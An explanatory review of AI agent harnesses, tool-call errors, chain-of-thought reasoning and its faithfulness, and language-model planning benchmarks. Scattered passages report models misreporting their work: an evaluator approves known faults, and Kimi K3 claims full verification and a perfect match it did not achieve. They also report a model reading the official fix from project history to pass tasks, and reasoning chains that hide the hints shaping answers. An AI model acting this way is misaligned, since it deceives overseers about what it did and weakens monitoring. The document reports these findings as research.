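These gains shrank or disappeared when the model had only a few turns, as one would expect if much of the benefit comes from noticing and repairing mistakes. The main experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest models. If it holds for them, it matters most for actions that cannot be undone, such as a bank transfer, because the model cannot repair those mistakes.

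### What a harness adds

The loop needs only a few lines of code, but commercial harnesses do much more, largely because of the context window. The window holds every message, file and command output, and Anthropic warns Claude Code users that performance degrades as it fills.

One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a harness reduced 1,450 messages (about 834,000 tokens) to three (7,800 tokens). The summary kept the output file's location, the scores so far, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume. Another remedy is to start again with an empty context and a file of notes. An engineer at Anthropic found this necessary with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, even after compaction, tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its limit.

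The same engineer split the work of building whole applications among three instances of a model. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to test it. Before each stage of work, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. They communicated through files, which also served as memory.

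When a single model instance was asked to build a program for making video games, the games in it did not respond to input. The three-part harness produced a program with a playable game, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This comparison is one engineer's judgement of one pair of runs. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it would find real faults and then approve the work anyway.

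With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer could stop dividing the work into stages, and the evaluator was no longer worth running for easier tasks. The engineer said that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own".

### Is the competence in the model or in the harness?

Some comparisons suggest that the harness matters a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small set of software repair tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% under one harness and 34% under another. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. Changing the model can also make a large difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that under a single harness, scores on software repair rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

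Most of these figures come from single runs, and results vary between runs of the same system. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult software repairs, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every harness, including one that offers only a command line. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks.

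Li and colleagues found much larger differences. They tested five models in four harnesses, plus two models in their makers' own harnesses, on three sets of tasks. Under a harness called OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 hard command-line tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. Under one called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. They conclude that the ranking of the models reverses, but they ran each pairing of model and harness only once. If repeats vary as much as Liu and Han's did, about eight of the 63 outcomes would change by chance. Claude's lead of five tasks under OpenHands could therefore be luck, but its deficit of 19 under PI is much too large to be explained that way.

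How runs failed helps reconcile the two sets of results. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs ended with the model waiting for a command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required argument. In Liu and Han's clearest loss, one harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points on a model that often wrote long replies, because it did not resume replies that had hit a length limit. In all these cases the harness interrupted the loop, so the model got no chance to use feedback. Harnesses that keep the loop intact seem to differ much less.

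*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) also provides some evidence from outside programming, measuring compliance with rules of conduct in banking. One model complied in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer, and in 82.1% when the model could reach the rules only by searching for them. Another model complied at about the same rate in every harness.

So most of the competence seems to come from the model, at least for software repair. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task in 45. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. Still, a model needs a working harness to do anything, and training can make its skill depend on a particular one. In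 another study they cite, models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

### Errors in tool calls

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) distinguishes selection errors from argument errors. In a selection error, the model calls the wrong tool, invents one or omits a call. In an argument error, the values it passes to the tool are malformed, missing, wrong or made up. In the repair task, searching the web instead of running the test would be a selection error, and trying to edit a file that doesn't exist would be an argument error. A model can also make a correct call and misread the result, for example by treating a skipped test as a passed one.

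Models differ in which selection errors they make. On WildToolBench, introduced in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Thinking refused 24.6% of the time and chose the wrong tool 8.0% of the time, while Grok 4 refused 3.7% of the time and chose the wrong tool 24.1% of the time. Both models are now old. Arguments of the wrong type and invented arguments were rarer for every model tested, so the syntax of calls was no longer the main difficulty. Wrong argument values are a more persistent problem, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested made such errors consistently.

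Stronger models are better at ignoring useless tools. In *ToolMATH* (2026), Claude 4.6 answered 98.4% of mathematics problems correctly with only the right tools available and 97.8% with only distracting ones. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 57.9% to 49.8%, and called a tool on 67% of problems when only distracting tools were available. However, GPT-5 scored 99% while calling tools on no more than about 5% of problems, so for the best models the benchmark mainly tests whether they refrain from using tools. *StateAlign* (2026) reports that some models trained for tool use by reinforcement learning did better on long tool-use tasks than the originals but were also more prone to call tools when no suitable one was available.

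Li and colleagues' command-line tasks are a harder test of current models. GPT-6 Astra under PI had the best result, 60%, while Kimi K3 reached at most 29% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 10%. The models usually handled explicit errors well. Li and colleagues closely examined ten pairs of runs, in which the models most often responded to a sign of failure by diagnosing or patching the problem. This worked in 116 of 133 cases.

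Kimi K3 was much worse at judging whether its work was finished. In its best harness, it failed 45 of the 63 tasks, and in 35 of those it reported that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a hidden reference exactly. Kimi K3 couldn't see the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. It fixed many real faults, but removed the last mismatch by comparing frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output. When the harness prompted it to check again, it repeated the same comparison for seven more turns and then reported a perfect match, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. Under a different harness, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining fault and passed every test.

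## What does step-by-step reasoning add, and does it drive what the model does?

Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The thoughts in *ReAct* were an early form. There is strong evidence that this text contributes to the model's computation. People also read it as an explanation of what the model did, but that is a much less safe assumption.

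### Why writing steps helps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position, a layer combines what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. Results move only upward, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence, each using the last one's result, in a single pass. A longer input adds calculations in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

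A model can get around the limit by writing a token. The next pass takes that token as input to its first layer, so it can start from a result that the previous pass needed all its layers to compute.

Suppose five people occupy five rooms and a document lists who swaps rooms with whom. A model that writes down the state after each swap produces something like this:

| Swap | Rooms afterwards |
| --- | --- |
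| (start) | Ann 1, Ben 2, Cal 3, Dee 4, Eve 5 |
| Ann and Ben | Ann 2, Ben 1, Cal 3, Dee 4, Eve 5 |
| Ben and Cal | Ann 2, Ben 3, Cal 1, Dee 4, Eve 5 |
| Ann and Dee | Ann 4, Ben 3, Cal 1, Dee 2, Eve 5 |

Each row depends only on the row above and one swap, however long the list is. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers, but it can handle more than one swap per layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that models trained on this kind of problem learn something close to an associative scan, which merges neighbouring swaps into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging and a thousand take ten. A deep network can therefore in principle handle quite long lists without writing anything, but its fixed number of layers still limits the length because longer lists need more rounds.

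### The formal result

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in this way. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

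ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. The left side therefore means that a transformer can imitate t steps of any such machine by writing about t tokens. If t(n) can be any polynomial, such as n² or n³, the two sides meet, and the problems the transformer can solve are exactly those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

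Transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. If the standard conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true, this class excludes tracking five items through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements, and five is the smallest number for which this holds. A transformer can solve this problem by writing a chain of reasoning whose length is proportional to the number of rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem where a chain that grows only logarithmically with the input would help.

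These proofs assume an idealised network whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The left side also assumes small changes to the usual architecture and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others. The simplified attention may not matter much, since a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, includes a newer proof that transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine, given an unlimited chain.

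A more serious limitation is that the theorem proves suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five items. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote the intermediate results learned the task. Control models that were trained with the intermediate results as extra labels, but could not write them before answering, did not do nearly as well, so the benefit came from the writing and not just from the extra information during training.

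Li, Liu and colleagues also explain the earlier finding that models prompted to write a row of dots instead of reasoning do no better than models that answer immediately. The dots give the network extra passes but don't carry results from one pass to the next.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, November 2026) tested a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters on the five-item problem. With two rearrangements to combine, the model got 3 of 100 cases right without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 with it. Without reasoning, it typically copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. The theorem concerns arbitrarily long lists, so it can't explain this failure on two rearrangements, which take very little depth to combine. The model had presumably not learned to combine them in one pass. With reasoning, it made no mistakes at 8, 16 or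 32 rearrangements, but at 256 only one run in four was correct throughout.

Lee also tested ten models on documents listing 1,000 room swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five documents, while four other models solved none. Sonnet's reasoning grew almost in proportion to the number of swaps, from a median of about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps to 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000. A chain of thought can serve as working memory, but a tool is better for exact bookkeeping. When the models only had to extract the swaps from short chunks of text and an ordinary program applied them in order, the seven models tested at every length solved every document, and Sonnet's cost on the longest ones fell by more than half.

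### Training a model to reason

Models first wrote chains of thought in response to prompts that contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models instead learn to write long chains through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks, as in *ReTool*. The best-documented early case is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

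In each round of training, the model writes 16 outputs for the same question. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward for correctness. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The training method then compares each output with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

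Here rᵢ is the reward for output i, std is the standard deviation, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Training pushes up the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of tokens in outputs with a negative advantage. It also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

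Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 were correct, the advantages would be 0.58 and −1.73. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from them, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

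DeepSeek first applied this method to a pretrained model without showing it any example solutions. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started writing "wait" much more often. Nobody had written demonstrations of these behaviors for it, although its pretraining text must contain many examples of people correcting themselves.

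The resulting chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so it reinforces whatever text leads to correct answers. It doesn't directly reward text that people can follow or that accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

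### What longer reasoning buys

Developers now let users set how much a model reasons, usually as an "effort" level, and more reasoning helps a great deal on some hard tasks. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks for agents, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 35.0% at low effort to 50.6% at maximum effort, while it wrote 3.4 times as many tokens and cost nearly twice as much. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the judgement of agents that run experiments, Claude Opus named the mechanism missing from the experiment in 35% of runs at its default setting and 92% at the second-highest, but the highest setting added only one more point. Some other models, including the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no detectable improvement on the benchmark's interval score at their highest settings.

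The gains are much smaller on multiple-choice questions. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that giving four models eight times the reasoning allowance raised their scores by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. The models used at most a fifth of the larger allowance on average, so the limit wasn't holding down their scores.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covered a wider range of tasks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their token budgets counted everything a model read and wrote, including tool results, and models could submit repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on a set of only 12 very hard mathematics problems, averaged across models. On a test of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests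 that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. This fits the earlier finding that tool-use training mainly improves recovery from mistakes.

Higher effort can also change what an agent does, which complicates the comparison. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort levels in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* In one set of software repair tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix, which GPT-5.6 Sol read on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. Its score at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59% when the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, so part of what looked like better reasoning was a more thorough search for the answer.

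Sun and colleagues also found that models at higher effort failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance produces reversals about this often, so these reversals are weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. The evidence that it raises cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

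Longer reasoning seems to hurt on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange, and surrounded the question with irrelevant calculations. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer and kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found lower accuracy with longer reasoning on all its benchmarks when the prompt contained misleading material. It compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. But a false start could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer, so the length itself may not be the cause.

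### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A chain of thought can cause an answer and still be a poor explanation of it. Suppose a user asks a chemistry question and mentions that they think the answer is B. The model argues for B on chemical grounds, then answers B. The argument may well have made "B" the likely next token. But if the user's remark led the model to argue for B instead of C, the explanation leaves out an important cause of the answer.

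In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned what had influenced their answers. In some prompts, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. In others, they added a remark suggesting an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. The models often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

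Those models had not learned to reason by reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the same idea to models that had. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When adding the hint switched the model to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average, so the models were not omitting it for brevity.

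*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so someone reading only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. In 11.8%, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place, and in the remaining third or so, it acknowledged the hint in its answer.

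These rates look much better than Anthropic's, but the comparison is unreliable because the models differ and the results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A chain might, for example, contain both a mention of the hint and a statement that it was ignored. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% under one automatic classifier and 82.6% under another. Differences of ten points between studies may therefore come more from the classifier than from the models.

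Models can also leave bad reasoning unacknowledged when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) identified answers to mathematics problems that used an illogical step to skip over a gap. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own answers in a separate session, it flagged all 13 confirmed cases, but also 40 of the other 56 answers. Its flags are therefore weak evidence that it could have recognised the flaws when it wrote those steps.

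A more direct test of causation is to interrupt the reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each step and made the model answer immediately, working mostly with small models that reason about images. These models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, yet went on to write many steps. In such cases the models didn't need the written reasoning to find the answer, but it could still change their answer, sometimes from right to wrong. Stopping each chain at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Doing this in practice would require already knowing the answers, and the figure also includes lucky guesses.

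### When the task requires the reasoning

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 post titled *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that these experiments use tasks on which the model has little need to write anything. For example, a model can use a hint that the answer is B without working anything out. The researchers replaced the simple hints with clues that a model could use only after several steps of calculation. The chains of thought then almost always showed the model using the clue.

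Theory supports the same conclusion. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the network can carry out in one pass, some intermediate results have to go through the text. For example, Lee's 27-billion-parameter model could almost never combine two rearrangements without writing, so when it tracks 32 of them correctly, it very likely relies on the states it writes down.

How reassuring this is depends on how much a model can do without writing, which varies between models and can change with training. One model may have to write out steps for a task that another can complete in a single pass. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text will be readable, since a model could in principle write intermediate results in a form that people don't recognise. And it applies only to the steps that the calculation needs. A coding assistant may have to write out how a function handles an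 empty list to repair it, but it doesn't have to write that it is trying to pass the test rather than make the program work.

Agents also leave a trajectory, the sequence of their actions and the results, alongside the chain of thought. When Sun and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Luna, it averaged 21.5 model calls on tasks that it solved at every setting, compared with 5.4 at low effort. Some of the work seems to have moved from the reasoning into the trajectory. The trajectory is better evidence of what an agent did than its stated reasons are, because it records the actions themselves.

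### Planning a rhyme

Some planning happens inside the network before any of it appears in the text. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete rhyming couplets. One first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing most of the line and then looking for a word that rhymed and fit, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

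The researchers looked at the model's features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" instead, it wrote a different line ending in "green". *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) recounts that the intervention changed the ending only when the researchers applied it at the line break. This is strong evidence for planning, because the altered activity came several words before the word it changed, and the model adapted the words in between.

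*What's the plan?* (2026) splits this behaviour into two parts: forward planning, in which the model represents the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme could be read much better from the activity at the first line's last word and at the line break than from later positions. At the line break, this information appeared only in larger models. But the fact that researchers can read information from a network does not show that the network uses it.

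Interventions on open models have had mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme. On its own, this is weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's, because a model that doesn't plan ahead also has to use the sound stored at the end of the first line to produce a rhyme, so changing that sound would change its rhyme too.

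Hanna and Ameisen therefore also checked the words in between. They gave the partial second lines written under the intervention back to the same models without it. The models returned to the original rhyme only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% after their original partial lines. This suggests that the intervention had shifted the earlier words towards the new rhyme. But with the intervention in place, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words, so they didn't need the altered words to get there.

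*Planning or Improvisation?* tried to reproduce the intervention at the line break in open models and failed. The injected word was the first word of the line in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines that contained it, and the rhyme never changed. These results would all be compatible if the open models store the rhyme mainly at the last word of the first line and Claude 3.5 Haiku carries it forward to the line break. Alternatively, the tools for finding features in open models may miss the relevant ones. Either way, the exact mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be typical.

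The rhyme studies show that a model that predicts one token at a time can still prepare for a later one, even though nobody trained it specifically to do so. Wu and his co-authors had written in 2021 that foundation models often only predict the next low-level step.

Planning a task is much harder than planning a rhyme. The rhyme is a single word a few words away, many lines could lead to it, and one word choice rarely rules it out. In a task, each action can change which actions are possible next. An assistant that deletes a file can no longer read it, and a robot can't pick up a box until it has moved whatever is on top. To choose a good sequence of actions, a model has to work out the state after each step, often for several alternative sequences. That is closer to tracking the room swaps, which models do far better when they write the steps down.

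## Can language models plan?

Classical planning studies simplified problems in which the planner knows everything about the starting situation and each action always has the same result. A program can check whether a plan works, so researchers don't have to judge plans by how sensible they look. Language models did badly on these problems until 2024. The strongest now match the best specialised planning programs, though the comparison depends a lot on the choice of problems.

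### What a planning problem is

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, set out the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. If the current state s contains all the preconditions of action a, performing a leads to the state

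s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action deletes and adds. A planning problem consists of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, which is a set of facts to make true. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal. It is optimal if no valid plan costs less, which in the simplest case means that none is shorter.

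The usual test case is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time between towers on a table. The hand can unstack a block from another block, pick one up from the table, put one down on the table, or stack one on another block. It can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, give an example with three towers. From top to bottom, they are:

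- b1, b7, b4, b2
- b6, b3
- b5, b8

Suppose the goal is to have b6 on b2. Three blocks cover b2, and removing each one takes two actions. Moving b6 takes two more:

1. Unstack b1 from b7 and put it down.
2. Unstack b7 from b4 and put it down.
3. Unstack b4 from b2 and put it down.
4. Unstack b6 from b3 and stack it on b2.

These eight actions are an optimal plan. When the blocks named in the goal all start in different towers and the lowest of them is already on the table, Bohnet and colleagues calculate the optimal length as

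C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(k − 1).

Here k is the number of goal blocks, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and the sum runs over the goal blocks. In the example, the depths are 3 for b2 and 0 for b6, so C = 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal would also be valid but take 12 actions. A plan that begins by unstacking b4 is invalid because b7 is still on top of it.

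Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the types of fact and the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. In PDDL, unstacking looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
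```

A classical planner is a program that takes any such description and searches for a plan by working out which states it can reach with one action, then with two, and so on. The number of states grows very quickly, so the planner estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores those that seem closest first. One old way to estimate this distance is to assume that actions never delete facts, which makes the remaining problem much easier. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that this estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the optimal plan across three domains. Some planners, such as the widely used LAMA, accept any valid plan. Optimal planners must also rule out every shorter plan, which usually takes far more search.

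### The case that models only retrieve plans

PlanBench, released in 2022 and expanded in 2023, tried to separate planning from memory. A model that produces a good plan for an everyday task may have worked it out or may have seen something similar in training. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues therefore generated 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They gave the models the rules and one solved example in plain English, and used a program to check the answers.

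GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems, and an earlier model, InstructGPT, solved 6.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a state and a series of possible actions, it correctly predicted the resulting state 31.8% of the time. It succeeded 87% of the time when the plan in the prompt's example would also solve the new problem. This is what we would expect if GPT-4 copies plans more easily than it constructs them.

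The benchmark also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and facts with misleading words, and another version that replaces them with random strings. A classical planner treats all these versions as the same problem. GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of the Mystery problems, and most other models of the time solved fewer. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into the ordinary ones, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

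Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory. They divided planning into two parts: knowing what the actions do and which recipes usually work, and assembling this knowledge into a sequence whose steps don't interfere with each other. They argued that models were good at the first part and that people mistook this for the second, because a plan for something like a wedding can look complete if nobody intends to carry it out.

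They also argued that models can't check plans. In their experiments on graph colouring, where connected points must get different colours, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues' most general argument was that a model spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the question is, so it can't be reasoning in a principled way. This is a good argument about a single token, but it is much weaker against a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps extend what a transformer can compute. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a chain of thought changes the question, which seems hasty if the model writes the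 chain itself. They also found that prompting the models of the time to write a chain of thought did little to improve the models' plans.

In the proposed LLM-Modulo system, a language model suggests a plan and outside checkers test it. If the plan fails, the checkers' criticisms go back to the model, which tries again. In Blocksworld, for example, a checker might report that the first action is impossible because block b7 is on top of block b4. If the checkers are correct, the system never accepts an invalid plan, but it may find no plan at all if the model never suggests a valid one. This method solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

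The loop resembles a coding assistant that runs a test after each edit. The main difference is that a mistake in a proposed plan does no harm, while an assistant's edit takes effect before the test runs.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on PlanBench (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. Its score fell to 52.8% on the Mystery problems and 37.3% on those with random strings, but earlier models had scored close to zero on both.

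o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed plans of at least 20 actions. It also often failed to recognise impossible goals. Researchers made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory requirement, such as having block x on block y and block y on block x. The model identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem.

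Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati partly revised their view, describing o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, still recommended putting o1 inside an LLM-Modulo loop, as a better but fallible source of suggestions.

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. Their puzzles included Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, got rapidly worse as the puzzles grew, and eventually solved none. Near the size at which they stopped solving any, they also began to write less reasoning.

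A reply by Lawsen made two objections. The first was that a model that has to list every move may reach its output limit even if it knows the method. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. The second was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them.

The second objection removes those puzzles from the evidence. The first explains failures on the largest towers but not on medium ones, since eight disks take only 255 moves. Newer models also do better. A revised version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), updated to cover newer models, reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size without help.

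*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse on a task that requires almost no planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The study reduced the game to a straight corridor with one box, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the far end. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B all got much worse when the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

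Unlike the Apple researchers, Monti and colleagues found that the models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same step until they hit the output limit. They seem to have failed mainly because they miscounted. They had to work out the corridor's length from a row of identical characters, and a small chance of error at each character adds up.

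Monti and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest a fundamental limit on planning ahead, because the player has no choices to make and the test mainly measures counting. Success rates also varied widely between models when La Malfa and colleagues looked at corridors with lengths of 90 to 100, from about 13% for GPT-5-mini to 34% for GPT-5 and 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Matching the classical planners

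The broadest comparison of language models with classical planners so far is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The standard validation program, VAL, checked the models' plans. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the original PlanBench set.

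GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. In a revised version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner, a competition winner called Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

The results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while the classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 30. Gemini solved only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. With a different mix of domains, Scorpion Maidu could easily have had the higher total.

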